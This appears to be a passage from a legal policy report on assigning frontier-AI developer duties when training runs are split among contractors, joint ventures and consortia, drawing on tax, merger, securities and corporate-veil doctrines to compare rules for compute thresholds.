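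Financial risk also differs from the risk these laws address. A contractor that loses $50 million when a model scores badly has a strong reason to make the model capable, but not necessarily to make it safe. The contract's payment terms are therefore good evidence of whose project it was, but they don't reliably show who could have prevented an accident.

Under the credit, a company can count what it pays to use another firm's computer for research if the other firm owns and operates the computer, keeps it off the company's premises, and is not renting it to the company as the "primary user". The last condition probably made sense for the time-sharing of the 1980s, when many customers shared one mainframe. A frontier run may occupy a whole cluster for months, which would make the customer the primary user and could disqualify the payment.

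The rule is useful for AI law because it assumes that the customer does the research and the computer's owner merely supplies a tool. The condition about primary users should not carry over, because filling an entire cluster with its own run strengthens a customer's claim to have trained the model.

The same regulation also counts scientists and the managers who directly supervise them as doing research, but not more senior managers, even if they are scientists themselves. By analogy, a customer's engineer who gives the contractor's staff daily instructions would be helping to train the model. The chief executive's approval of the budget would be better evidence that the customer initiated the run than that it helped train the model.

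### Who makes a product that a contractor builds

Tax law has a different test for manufacturing. The United States taxes some sales profits of American groups' foreign subsidiaries immediately, but generally not if the subsidiary made the goods itself. Many companies now design a product and pay a contractor to build it. Under Treasury rules published in the IRS's *Internal Revenue Bulletin* (2009), a subsidiary that uses a contractor counts as the manufacturer if its own employees made a "substantial contribution" to making the product.

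The regulation lists seven kinds of activity to consider, each of which has a rough equivalent in training:

| Manufacturing activity | Equivalent in a training run |
|---|---|
| Overseeing and directing production | reviewing the run and deciding to change or stop it |
| Physical work too minor to count as manufacturing alone | running a small stage of training |
| Choosing materials or vendors, or controlling the goods | choosing data and its suppliers, or controlling checkpoints |
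| Managing costs or capacity | deciding how many chips to use and when |
| Controlling production logistics | moving data and checkpoints between sites |
| Quality control | testing checkpoints |
| Developing or directing the design or technology | designing the model and the training method |

None of these activities is essential, and doing a particular number of them is not enough by itself. Each counts according to its economic importance to the product. In one example, a product's value comes mainly from its materials and design, and the contractor needs little supervision, so choosing the materials and designing the product matter more than overseeing the factory.

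Contractual rights don't count unless the company uses them. In another example, a company owns the technology and has a contractual right to direct the contractor, but its employees never exercise that right, so the company is not the manufacturer. It becomes the manufacturer once its employees design the product, check its quality, control logistics and direct the contractor. Owning the materials and bearing financial risk don't count either, which is the opposite of the approach in *Fairchild*.

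In one example about automated production, a company owns software that takes orders, buys materials and checks quality without human involvement, and a few technicians keep it running. Its parent's employees develop the software, judge the results and decide when to stop production. The company is not the manufacturer, because its parent's staff make the important decisions. A managed service that trained models automatically would raise the same question, and the regulator would need to know which people set its limits and reviewed its output.

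More than one company can qualify as the manufacturer of the same product. In the regulation's example, one customer designs a product and chooses the materials, another designs the production process and manages the costs, and both supervise the contractor. Both customers count as manufacturers, regardless of which contributed more.

Applied to training, this test would usually exclude a company that only rents out chips, because it manages capacity and logistics but doesn't choose the data or design, or test the model. It would also exclude the buyer of a finished checkpoint, who contributed nothing to the training. A customer that commissions a model would qualify if its employees chose the data, reviewed checkpoints and changed the plan. Contractors that run the job would also qualify, since they do the physical work.

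The main disadvantage is uncertainty. Some commentators asked the Treasury to treat 20 per cent of manufacturing costs as automatically substantial, but it refused because no single figure would suit every industry. In AI law, the rule on unused rights would also let a customer avoid becoming a developer by ordering an enormous model and never checking how the contractor was training it. A customer's power to stop the run should therefore count towards treating it as a developer, even if it never used that power.

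### Functions that earn a return

International tax rules divide the profits from an intangible asset, such as a patent or a set of model weights, among the related companies that helped create it. Countries use guidelines from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) to stop corporate groups from moving profits to low-tax subsidiaries. TPguidelines' *Identifying intangibles* (2022) reproduces the OECD's instruction to examine who performed the important functions, and took the risks, in developing, enhancing, maintaining, protecting and exploiting an intangible.

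International Tax Review's *TP controversy* explains that the legal owner of an intangible is the starting point for deciding who gets paid for its use. But according to Tax Notes International (2018), legal ownership alone doesn't determine who is entitled to the returns. A subsidiary that only holds a patent can't keep all the profit from research that its sister company planned and carried out.

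For a model, pretraining would be development and post-training would be enhancement. Maintenance would include later updates, protection would include securing the weights against theft, and exploitation would mean selling the model or access to it. If a group moved the finished weights to a subsidiary with no staff, the legal owner would change, but not who did this work.

The OECD's approach is better suited to dividing profit than to naming a developer, because profit can be split among several companies. Some safety duties could still be assigned by function. The company that stores the weights is best placed to report a theft, and the one that runs the service will usually see dangerous use first. Neither can write a convincing safety framework without information from the company that trained the model. The OECD guidelines also concern related companies, so they are only an analogy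 when the customer and the contractor are unrelated.

### One customer and two contractors

Suppose a customer called Delta wants a model that takes 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train. It hires two unrelated contractors, North and South. North does the first half of the training, and South continues from North's checkpoint to the finished model. Delta approves the design, pays both firms fixed fees whatever the outcome and owns all the weights. Neither contractor may use them afterwards.

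The table shows how much computing each test would attribute to each company, in units of 10^26 operations, and what happens if the contract changes.

| Contract terms | Who operated | Who paid and bore the risk | Who holds the rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed fees; Delta owns everything | North 0.6, South 0.6 | Delta 1.2 | Delta 1.2 |
| Payment only on success; Delta owns everything | North 0.6, South 0.6 | North 0.6, South 0.6 | Delta 1.2 |
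| Fixed fees; all three may use the finished model | North 0.6, South 0.6 | Delta 1.2 | Delta, North and South, 1.2 each |

By the operating test, no company reaches the threshold on any of these terms. By the risk test, Delta reaches it under the original contract but not when payment depends on success, although the engineers, chips and model are the same. By the rights test, Delta always reaches it, but in the last row each contractor is also counted as having used the full 1.2.

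At Heim's price and 40 per cent utilisation, the chips for the whole run would cost about $150 million, or $75 million for each contractor. Few small firms could wait until delivery to be paid that much, so a contract that made payment depend on success would probably include advances. Delta would still bear most of the risk if the contractors could keep the advances after a failure, but the contractors would bear it if they had to repay them, as Fairchild would have had to.

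Applying the substantial contribution test would require more facts. Delta would probably qualify if ten of its engineers chose the data and reviewed the results each week. If it only signed the contracts and approved the design, it probably would not, even though both contractors were working for it.

Under California's SB 53, Delta is the best candidate for a frontier developer because it initiated a particular run, knew the run's size and arranged the computing for its own purpose. North and South could each point out that they used only 0.6. In Illinois, South could also be a developer because it trained the finished model, and the Illinois definition does not mention how much computing the person used. A regulator in New York could argue that all three acted in concert, although North may never have spoken to South.

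A contractor's job can also change after it signs. If South fails and Delta asks North to finish the model, North's share rises to 1.2 and North becomes a frontier developer under the operating reading too. North should ask at the start for the model's planned total and for notice of any change, because if its revenue is above $500 million, it may need a safety framework before it accepts the extra work.

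### Duties on compute providers

A compute provider that has not trained anything may still be able to tell a regulator who has. Executive Order 14110 used providers in this way, telling the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies developing models above 10^26 operations and from anyone who acquired or held a very large computing cluster. Such a cluster was initially defined as a group of closely connected machines in one data centre that could perform 10^20 operations a second, roughly the capacity of 100,000 H100 chips. The owner had to report the cluster's location and power, but did not become the developer of the models that customers trained there.

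The order also told the department to propose a rule requiring American cloud companies to report any foreigner who used their services to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025.

The Commerce Department had proposed two rules but adopted neither when Trump revoked Biden's order. The first, proposed in January 2024, would have required cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities and report the training runs covered by the order. The second, proposed in September 2024, would have required quarterly reports from American companies that planned, within six months, to train a model with more than 10^26 operations or acquire a cluster above the size limit. The identity checks also rested on an order that Trump had signed in January 2021, so they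 kept part of their legal basis after the revocation.

California's vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have gone further by also covering domestic customers. The operator of a large cluster would have had to check a customer's identity, payment details and purpose whenever the customer used enough computing to train a covered model. It would also have had to assess whether the customer intended to train one, keep records for seven years and be able to shut down the customer's training. The power to stop a training run cannot identify the developer by itself, because the bill would have required every operator of a large cluster to have it.

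Researchers had also argued for such duties. In October 2023, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that compute providers check their customers, an idea borrowed from banking. In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim and colleagues described four roles for providers: securing the systems they host, keeping records, verifying what customers do and enforcing rules against customers who break them. Those roles suit a company that can see how much computing a customer uses and cut off its access, but doesn't design the customer's models.

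Splitting a training run would have weakened most of these checks. If North and South rented from different cloud companies, neither cloud company would have had to check its customer under SB 1047, because 0.6 × 10^26 operations are too few to train a covered model. The Commerce Department's January proposal depended on what the cloud company knew, and neither company would have known about the other half of the run.

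The state laws that followed contain no comparable checks. SB 53 and the New York and Illinois acts place their main duties on frontier developers, and a company does not become a frontier developer by supplying chips. A cloud company that also trains its own frontier models has duties for those models, but not for its customers' models. The EU AI Act likewise places its duties for general-purpose models on the model's provider, which may need the data centre's usage records to document the training.

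Export controls are the closest thing to a federal duty on compute providers. In May 2025 the Commerce Department warned that a company may need a licence to supply advanced chips to a foreign cloud provider, or to support its work, if the company knows the provider will train models for Chinese customers with certain military or weapons uses. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled chips over the internet. Both measures depend on who the customer is and what it might do with the model. If Delta, North and South were all American companies training a commercial chatbot, neither measure would require their cloud suppliers to report the run.

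## Assigning responsibility in joint ventures and consortia

In a commissioned run, one company orders the model and another trains it. Partners in a joint venture or consortium may instead share the planning, the training and the finished weights, so a regulator may not find one company in charge. Which companies count as developers then depends on whether the partners set up a company, what they agreed and, in New York, whether they acted in concert.

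### A company with two equal owners

Suppose two unrelated companies, East and West, each own half the shares of a third company, Venture, and each appoint half of its directors. Venture pretrains a model with 0.8 × 10^26 operations. West generates private synthetic data for the model and East applies reinforcement learning, using 0.3 × 10^26 operations each, for a total of 1.4 × 10^26. Last year East earned $400 million, West $300 million and Venture $20 million, all from outside customers.

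In American merger law, East and West are both ultimate parents of Venture, so Venture belongs to two "persons" at once under the FTC's rules. *Corporations or unincorporated entities at time of formation*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires both owners, but not the new company, to notify the government when they form a large enough venture of this kind. If Venture later buys another firm, both parents count as buyers, according to an example in the Code of Federal Regulations (2010). East and West do not become affiliates of each other, because neither controls the other.

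EU law reaches a similar result through joint control, which exists when two or more companies can each block another company's strategic decisions and therefore have to agree on them. Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026) gives a 50:50 venture with mutual vetoes as a typical example. In its notice on merger jurisdiction, the European Commission (2008) treats two parents with equal votes as the clearest case, even if they have no formal agreement, though a casting vote for one parent would end that equality.

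Venture usually has no parent under either the 80 per cent tax test or its "more than 50 per cent" version. Unusual share classes can create an exception, because a partner can meet the test by either votes or value. For example, a partner with half the votes and preference shares worth 80 per cent of the company would be its parent.

The table shows how much computing each test would count if California used it to define affiliates and also added affiliates' computing together. Amounts are in units of 10^26 operations.

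| Test | Venture's revenue | East's revenue | Venture's computing | East's computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US merger notification | $720 million | $420 million | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| EU turnover rules | $720 million | $410 million | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| 80% tax test | $20 million | $400 million | 0.8 | 0.3 |

SB 53 currently adds together only revenue. Under either merger test, the developer would pass the $500 million revenue threshold if it were Venture but not if it were East. The partners could therefore avoid the heavier duties by having East train the whole model, even if West still paid half the cost.

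East's EU figures are lower because the Commission divides a jointly controlled venture's turnover equally among the companies that control it, whatever their shareholdings. This helps avoid counting the same money twice. If a regulator divided computing the same way, East and West would have 0.7 each and neither would reach the threshold, which would defeat the threshold's purpose. A better idea to borrow is the Commission's rule of counting only the venture's sales to outsiders. If Venture trained on East's chips, East and Venture might both log the same operations, and a regulator should count them once.

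A venture can also be a separate company on paper while its parents make the decisions. In 2017 the Commission blocked a cement company jointly controlled by HeidelbergCement and Schwenk from making a purchase in Croatia. The parents argued unsuccessfully before the EU's General Court that the Commission could look past a working joint venture to its parents only if the venture was a shell or an obvious device for avoiding the rules. According to JD Supra, the parents are the relevant companies when they valued the deal, negotiated its structure and set the price. By analogy, East and West could be the developers if their staff designed the model, negotiated for the chips and chose the size of the run, even though Venture employed the people who carried it out.

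### A project with no company of its own

Venture is a legal entity, so it can own weights, hire an auditor and pay a penalty. If East and West instead run a project by contract alone, the project may have a name and a website but no legal existence, in which case only its members can owe duties.

Under California's partnership law, people who carry on a business for profit as co-owners form a partnership even if they don't intend to, and the partnership is a separate entity from its partners. If East and West trained a model together and split the profits, the state could argue that their partnership was the "person" that used all 1.4. That would partly make up for SB 53's lack of wording about groups.

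The argument is weaker when two companies each sell the model separately and keep their own income, because they are probably not co-owners of one business. It is also weaker for universities doing research together, which are not usually running a business for profit. Most collaboration agreements also state that the parties are not partners, and a court would consider that statement but need not accept it.

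New York's definition of a person expressly includes joint ventures. New York courts normally expect the members of a joint venture to share losses as well as profits, so many arrangements that companies call partnerships in press releases would not qualify. The state would have to rely on the phrase about acting in concert to cover those arrangements.

### Who coordinates a consortium

In the EU, when several organisations develop a model for a consortium, the coordinator is usually the provider. The European Commission adds that the consortium itself "might be the provider" and requires a case-by-case assessment.

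artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025) summarises this as depending on "the facts and contractual arrangements", but the Commission's own text does not mention contracts. A consortium agreement that names the provider is therefore useful evidence, not a binding answer. Otherwise the members could nominate whichever of them had the least money.

The guidelines do not define "coordinator". In EU-funded research, the coordinator is the member that deals with the funder and passes on the payments. It may be a university office with no part in the training, while another member's engineers design the model. The Commission's reasons for regulating providers suggest that the coordinator should be the member leading the technical work, because a provider has to assess the model's risks and answer questions about its training. But the ordinary meaning of "coordinator"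 fits the member handling the administration at least as well.

A consortium without legal personality may have no way to pay a fine if it is named as the provider. The guidelines do not specify whether its members would have to pay, or whether a member that left before the release would still be responsible. The guidelines apply only to the AI Act, so accepting the role of provider does not make a coordinator the only member that someone harmed by the model can sue.

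### What acting in concert requires

New York's RAISE Act treats a "group of persons acting in concert" as a person but does not define the phrase. Governor Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The act takes effect in January, so courts will have to start with what the phrase means elsewhere.

In *Rastelli v. Goodyear* (1992), New York's highest court considered a claim over the death of a man killed when a truck tyre and its rim came apart. The defendants included companies that made similar rims but not the one involved. The court held that companies do not act in concert merely by developing and marketing the same kind of product in parallel. They must have an express or tacit understanding to take part in a common plan.

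Section 13(d) of the US Securities Exchange Act requires investors to disclose when they own more than 5 per cent of a listed company's shares. Four investors could avoid this by each buying 4 per cent under one plan, so the section treats people as one person when they act as a "partnership, limited partnership, syndicate, or other group" in acquiring, holding or disposing of shares. Companies could similarly avoid a compute threshold by dividing a training run so that each company's share falls below it.

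The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, has decided several of the leading cases. In *Wellman v. Dickinson* (1982) and *Morales v. Quintel* (2001), it accepted that an agreement can be informal and that circumstantial evidence can prove it. The members must have combined to pursue a common objective, but they need not have agreed on every term.

In *Hallwood Realty Partners v. Gotham Partners* (2002), several investors had discussed a property company, had dealt with one another before and had bought the company's units over the same period. The trial judge still found that they had acted independently, and the Second Circuit upheld his decision. A court can treat contact and similar timing as evidence of a group, but it does not have to find that one exists.

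In *CSX v. Children's Investment Fund* (2011), a trial judge had found that two funds acted together in their dealings with the railway company CSX. The Second Circuit sent the case back for a more precise finding on whether they had combined for the purpose of acquiring CSX shares, because cooperating on some other aspect of their investment was not enough to make them a group.

The Securities and Exchange Commission drew a similar line in 2023. In its view, shareholders do not form a group merely by exchanging opinions about a company, but they may form one if a large investor tells others in advance about its disclosure to get them to buy, and they do.

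New York's AI law does not specify the purpose for which a group must act in concert. By analogy with *CSX*, the natural reading is that the group must act in concert to train the model. Otherwise, rival laboratories that lobbied together could count as one developer.

| Evidence about two companies | Likely result |
|---|---|
| They signed an agreement to train one model | acting in concert |
| They have no contract, but one prepares private checkpoints for a stage the other has planned | probably acting in concert |
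| One publishes its weights and the other independently builds on them | not acting in concert |
| They follow the same published method and rent from the same cloud company | not acting in concert |
| They share safety tests but train separate models | not in concert for training |

The phrase is harder to apply when every agreement runs through one company. Delta might hire its two contractors, North and South, without telling either about the other. In *Kotteakos v. United States* (1946), one man arranged fraudulent loans for many borrowers who had no connection with each other. The US Supreme Court treated these as several conspiracies, which it compared to the spokes of a wheel without a rim. On that reasoning, North and South would belong to one group only if each knew that it was training part of a larger project. Otherwise, a court might treat Delta and North as one pair and Delta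 and South as another, and compare each pair's 0.6 × 10^26 operations with the threshold separately.

### The exemption for Empire AI

The New York State Legislature's *Exceptions* (2026) exempts the Empire AI consortium and its research institute from the state's act by name. This exemption covers all their activities, whereas accredited colleges in the state are exempt only to the extent that they are doing academic research on AI models.

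Empire AI provides a shared computing centre at the University at Buffalo. CNYBJ's *New state budget includes funding for the Empire AI consortium* reported a state investment of $275 million and seven founding institutions, including Cornell, Columbia and the Flatiron Institute. By December 2025 the consortium had ten institutions, according to HR&Advisors' *Empire AI Impact Analysis* (2025). It is a non-profit corporation under the New York State Legislature's *New York state empire artificial intelligence research program* (2024), so the exempt body is a legal person separate from its members.

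A start-up that trained a model with Empire AI would not share Empire AI's exemption. Suppose Empire AI used 0.7 × 10^26 operations and the start-up used 0.5 × 10^26. The start-up could argue that an exempt body cannot belong to a group that owes duties, so only the start-up's own operations count toward its total. The state could answer that the exemption removes Empire AI's duties but that its operations still count. The state's reading better fits the purpose of a compute threshold, but the text does not settle the question.

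The exemption probably has little effect at present. Chip time for 10^26 operations would cost about $125 million, nearly half of the state's original investment, and many research groups share the machines.

### Three joint projects and their size

Apertus is a publicly funded Swiss model released in September 2025. The universities EPFL and ETH Zurich developed it with the national supercomputing centre, which is part of ETH Zurich. The largest version has 70 billion weights and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. At an estimated six operations per weight per token, training took about 6.3 × 10^24 operations, which is 63 per cent of the EU's threshold and 6 per cent of the American one. Even if the true figure were 30 per cent higher, it would be below both.

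Apertus's training compute is well above 10^23 operations, the Commission's guideline figure for a general-purpose model, so a release in the EU in the course of a commercial activity would need a provider. Two universities, which are separate legal persons, led the project together, and it is unclear which of them would be the provider under the coordinator rule. The choice matters little while the model stays below the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 operations. If its licence meets the Commission's conditions for open source, the provider can skip most of the technical documentation and need not appoint an EU representative, though it still needs a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. A successor trained with 60 per cent more compute would pass the threshold, and one of the universities would then have to be responsible for assessing systemic risk.

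New York's law might not cover the universities, however large the training run. Its definition of a person refers to "any other nongovernmental organization", which suggests that the legislature meant private bodies, and both universities are Swiss federal institutions. The law's exemption for colleges would not apply to them, because it covers only colleges in New York.

SpaceX and Cursor built Grok 4.5 together before SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor, and it is the project most likely to have passed both thresholds. The companies do not appear to have published its training compute. The research group Epoch AI estimated that Grok 4, released a year earlier, took about 5 × 10^26 operations. At 40 per cent utilisation, 100,000 chips as fast as an H100 would pass 10^26 operations in 29 days, and the Colossus supercomputer had about twice that many chips in 2025.

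If New York's act had been in force in July 2026, the computing agreement and the joint development work would have been strong evidence that the two companies acted in concert. SpaceX's revenue was far above $500 million, so the group would have been a large frontier developer. This would have mattered most for Cursor, because California's law might not cover it if its own share of the computing was small. In the EU, the provider would more likely be the company that released the model under the Grok name.

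Covenant-72B, completed in March 2026, was trained over a network that anyone with suitable hardware could join. In each round, participants downloaded the current weights, trained them on their own machines and uploaded a compressed version of the changes. The software then combined the changes from all participants. It also tested whether each contribution had reduced the model's errors, and a blockchain system paid useful contributors in digital tokens.

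The model has 72 billion weights and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, which comes to 4.8 × 10^23 operations. That is 5 per cent of the EU threshold and 0.5 per cent of the American one. But it is about five times the guideline figure for a general-purpose model, so a provider could have duties in Europe. If 20 participants had shared the work equally, each would have used 2.4 × 10^22 operations.

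The participants arguably acted in concert, since all knowingly worked on one model under one set of rules. But few could have changed its design, stopped the whole run or assessed the result. The team that chose the architecture and data, wrote the rules and published the weights could have done most of this, so it is a much better candidate for developer or provider.

Some future networks may have no such team. Courts have begun to consider similar questions about cryptocurrency projects that their users govern by voting. In 2023 a federal court in California held by default judgment that one such project, Ooki DAO, was an unincorporated association and therefore a "person" that the government could penalise. The next year, another judge there let a claim proceed on the theory that large investors in Lido DAO were general partners because they had helped to run it. Both cases offer a way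 to hold the people who govern an AI training network responsible, but they are weaker authority for penalising someone who only lent it a computer.

### Joint responsibility or one named company

Under joint responsibility, a regulator could require any member to perform all of the group's duties. East and West would gain nothing by assigning the model to an underfunded Venture, and each would have a reason to check the other's work. The regulator could also act before working out which member led the project.

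The disadvantage of treating East, West and Venture as one person is that a member may have to answer for facts it cannot discover. New York requires a frontier developer to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning enough to form a reasonable belief that one has occurred. Those 72 hours might start when a Venture engineer notices the problem, even if nobody tells East until the fourth day. The act lets a large frontier developer argue that someone else is responsible for the harm, but that would not excuse a missing report.

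Joint responsibility also works badly for large networks. A contributor with one server could face the same penalties as the organiser if the group's combined revenue exceeded $500 million, and a single large company among the contributors could push the total over that amount. Universities might refuse to lend machines on those terms.

A single named company is easier to find and can publish one consistent set of documents. New York already requires a large frontier developer to give the state a main contact and two alternates, so a group could file one disclosure statement naming its contacts. But the named company may lack the other members' training records or the money to fix a problem, and the others may lose interest in safety once the duty belongs to someone else.

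Existing disclosure laws combine the two approaches. Under the FTC's rules, an ultimate parent must file a merger notification but can authorise another company in its group to file for it. Members of a shareholder group under section 13(d) can file one joint statement. Each member is responsible for the information about itself, but not for information about the others unless it knows or has reason to believe that information is wrong.

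The shareholder rule suits East and West well. Venture could publish the safety framework and report incidents, while each parent answered for the accuracy of its own records and for passing on warnings in time. If Venture failed to file, the state could hold either parent responsible, because both had the power to make it comply. The server owners in a volunteer network cannot make its organisers comply, so the same rule would give them a duty they could not carry out.

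## Choosing a rule for new legislation

On a literal reading, California's SB 53 leaves the running case with a frontier model and no frontier developer. A legislature that wants to close that gap has to decide which persons its law should cover. It could choose among at least five rules:

- Own computing: the law covers a person that itself used more than 10^26 operations on one model.
- Affiliates: the law adds the computing that the person's affiliates used on the same model. The comparison below uses the 50 per cent test from American merger notification.
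- Concert: everyone who trains one model under a common plan counts as one person.
- Release: the law covers whoever has the right to use the finished weights or puts the model on the market.
- Spending: the law covers any corporate group that spends more than a set sum on AI in a year, however much computing its models took.

SB 53, read literally, uses the own-computing rule. New York's definition of a person contains a concert rule, and the EU's definition of a provider is a version of the release rule. Casper and colleagues' proposed definition, which covers legal entities in formal partnership, is a concert rule that requires a contract.

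### Six test cases

The table applies each rule to the same six cases and gives computing in units of 10^26 operations. Most of the companies appeared earlier in this report. Parent directs Alpha and Beta, Venture releases the joint venture's model, and North and South know about each other. The cloud company trains no models of its own. In the last case, three universities follow a plan that one of them runs, and that university keeps and releases the weights. Only Parent's group and the laboratory that published the open model spend more than $1 billion a year on AI.

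The second column names the companies that could change or stop the training, or decide on the release. "Right" means that a rule covers exactly those companies.

| Case | Should be covered | Own computing | Affiliates | Concert | Release | Spending above $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sister subsidiaries (0.9 and 0.5) | Parent's group | misses all | right | right | Beta; misses Parent and Alpha | right |
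| Equal joint venture (0.8, 0.3 and 0.3) | Venture, East and West | misses all | right | right | Venture; misses East and West | misses all |
| Hired contractors (0.6 each) | Delta | misses Delta | misses Delta | Delta; wrongly North and South | right | misses Delta |
| Minority investor supplies the chips (1.2) | Gamma | right | right | Gamma; perhaps wrongly the cloud company | right | misses Gamma |
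| Bank fine-tunes an open model (3.0) | original laboratory | right | right | right | laboratory; wrongly the bank | right |
| University consortium (0.4 each) | coordinating university | misses all | misses all | coordinator; wrongly the other two | right | misses all |

The own-computing rule fails whenever companies divide the work so that each one's share falls below the threshold, which is the problem a new law would need to solve. A broader definition of "used" would cover Delta.

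A regulator can usually apply the affiliate rule using share registers and shareholder agreements. It does not have to prove a common plan, as it would under a concert rule. But no ownership rule can cover Delta, because Delta owns no part of North or South.

The concert rule identifies the right company in all six cases, but it also covers companies that have little control over the model. North and South follow Delta's design and keep no weights, so neither could withdraw the finished model if it proved dangerous.

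Under the release rule, the developer is always a company with power over the finished model. But no company holds or releases a finished model while training is under way, so none would owe any duties during the run. Parent could also transfer the model to a subsidiary with no money. The rule would also cover the bank, because the bank has a right to use the weights it downloaded. A legislature could limit the rule to companies that release models, but the rule would then not cover a model that a company trained only for its own use.

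Open weights can raise a harder problem than the bank's case. Suppose a laboratory publishes a base model trained with 0.9 × 10^26 operations, and an unrelated start-up trains it further with another 0.5 × 10^26. The finished model took 1.4 × 10^26 operations, but of the five rules only the release rule covers the start-up. A legislature could attribute the earlier computing to anyone who adds a large share of their own, as the EU guidelines do when the addition exceeds one-third of the original model's computing. The start-up would exceed that threshold, having added 56 per cent, but the bank would not with its few weeks of fine-tuning.

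### Covering companies by what they spend

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue for a rule based on the company rather than the model.

Some risks don't come from any single model. A foreign government might steal a laboratory's secret training method, or a disloyal employee might sabotage its safety systems. Two models could be more dangerous together than apart if one is a capable autonomous agent and the other has dangerous biological knowledge. A law that regulates the company can address all of these risks, while a law that regulates models one at a time may not.

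They also think training compute is becoming a worse guide to a model's abilities. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from September 2024, could beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding but would almost certainly have fallen outside SB 1047. They count five to ten frontier companies in the United States, and this group changes more slowly than the companies' models, so a legislature would need to update a company-based trigger less often than one based on compute.

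The sample text covers any "individual or entity" that spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the previous calendar year or plans to spend that much in the current one. The figure is only illustrative.

A spending rule has one advantage when training is divided between companies. If Alpha and Beta each spent $600 million, the regulator could add the two sums without showing that both companies had worked on the same model. Spending on discarded runs and synthetic data would count too, so nobody would have to argue about whether to include it.

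The $1 billion threshold would miss smaller companies with powerful models. The chips for Gamma's model would cost roughly $150 million at the prices assumed earlier, so the rule would apply only if Gamma spent another $850 million in the same year. That is possible, because *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds* (Appenzeller and Perault, 2025) estimates that up to 90 per cent of the true cost of developing a model comes before the final run. On that estimate, Gamma's model could have cost up to $1.5 billion, though perhaps over several years.

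A lower threshold would cover more companies. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank's comparison of frontier AI laws, Michigan's House Bill 4668 would cover a developer that spent over $5 million on computing for a model and over $100 million on computing for all its models in the previous 12 months. The bill would cover Gamma, and it would cover Delta if Delta's fees to contractors counted. The three universities would spend about $50 million each, so the bill would cover them only if the state combined their spending.

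The sample text also has a gap, because "individual or entity" most naturally means each company separately. Under that reading, Alpha and Beta would not be covered at $600 million each. Ball and Ramakrishnan probably meant the principle to cover groups, since they refer elsewhere in the paper to "related entities acting in concert".

### Whether existing doctrines would stop evasion

Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge the objection that a developer could set up several companies and divide its research spending among them so that none passed the threshold. They reply that the law already has techniques for dealing with this: veil piercing, substantive consolidation, the integrated-enterprise test and banking law's tests for common control. They expect these to work even better for AI, because so few companies are at the frontier that bad-faith evasion would be obvious.

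Veil piercing lets a court hold a company's owner responsible for the company's liabilities. In New York, the claimant must generally show that the owner completely dominated the company in the transaction at issue and used that power to commit a fraud or wrong that injured the claimant. California courts ask whether the company and its owner were really separate, and whether treating them as separate would produce an unfair result. Typical evidence includes mixed bank accounts, missing records and far too little capital, all of which a large AI group with good lawyers would probably have avoided.

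*Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966) shows how demanding the doctrine of veil piercing is. A pedestrian injured by a New York taxi alleged that the fleet's owner had divided it among ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance. New York's highest court held that these allegations were not enough to make the owner personally liable, but it allowed the pedestrian to amend his complaint.

Success rates for veil-piercing claims vary with the kind of owner. Robert Thompson's *Piercing the Corporate Veil* (1991) examined about 1,600 American cases and found that courts pierced the veil in about 40 per cent of them. John Matheson's *The Modern Law of Corporate Groups* (2009) found a rate of about 20 per cent in cases involving parents and subsidiaries. Both studies counted reported decisions, so they don't give the odds for a new kind of claim under an AI law. Matheson's figure is still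 more relevant to Parent.

Sister companies are harder to hold liable for each other's conduct. Epps & Coulson's *Shared Enterprise Liability and Alter Ego Liability In California Law* explains that liability typically passes through the common owner, not directly from one affiliate to another. In *Mortimer v. McCool* (2021), which the article discusses, Pennsylvania's highest court accepted that liability could sometimes pass between sister companies but refused to allow it on the facts. Some California courts have allowed it.

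States could also make it harder to pierce the corporate veil. The Ohio Legislature's *S. B. No. 146*, as introduced, would shield the people and companies it covers from damages and civil penalties unless the claimant met the bill's test for piercing the veil. Courts often apply the law of the state where a company is incorporated, so a group could incorporate in a state whose law protects it.

A more basic limitation is that veil piercing normally passes on a liability that already exists. If neither Alpha nor Beta has spent $1 billion, neither has broken the law, and there is no liability to pass on to Parent. The regulator would need a court to disregard the companies' separateness when applying the threshold.

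The US Supreme Court did something similar in *Anderson v. Abbott* (1944). Federal law then required a national bank's shareholders to pay an extra sum if the bank failed, and some investors had exchanged their bank shares for shares in a holding company. The Court made the holding company's shareholders pay without any finding of fraud, reasoning that a corporation should not defeat a legislative policy even by accident. *Anderson* is probably the best precedent for adding Alpha's spending to Beta's. But in *Bestfoods*, the Court declined to assume that Congress had meant to displace ordinary company law without saying so.

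In substantive consolidation, a bankruptcy court pools the assets and debts of related companies so that all their creditors claim against one fund. In *In re Owens Corning* (2005), which Ball and Ramakrishnan cite, a federal appeals court held that, unless the creditors consent, a court may do this only if the companies had ignored their separateness so thoroughly that creditors treated them as one, or if their affairs had become so tangled that separating them would hurt every creditor. The court refused consolidation in that case. Companies use it fairly often in large bankruptcies, but frequently as part of a negotiated plan. It would not apply to solvent laboratories with orderly accounts.

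The integrated-enterprise test is much more useful, because regulators have used it to add companies' figures together. In *Radio & Television Broadcast Technicians v. Broadcast Service of Mobile* (1965), a labour dispute at an Alabama radio station fell under federal authority only if the employer's yearly receipts reached $100,000. The station's own receipts were too low, but it belonged to a group of stations. The Supreme Court counted the group's receipts after considering how far the stations' operations were connected, whether they shared management, who controlled labour relations, and who owned them.

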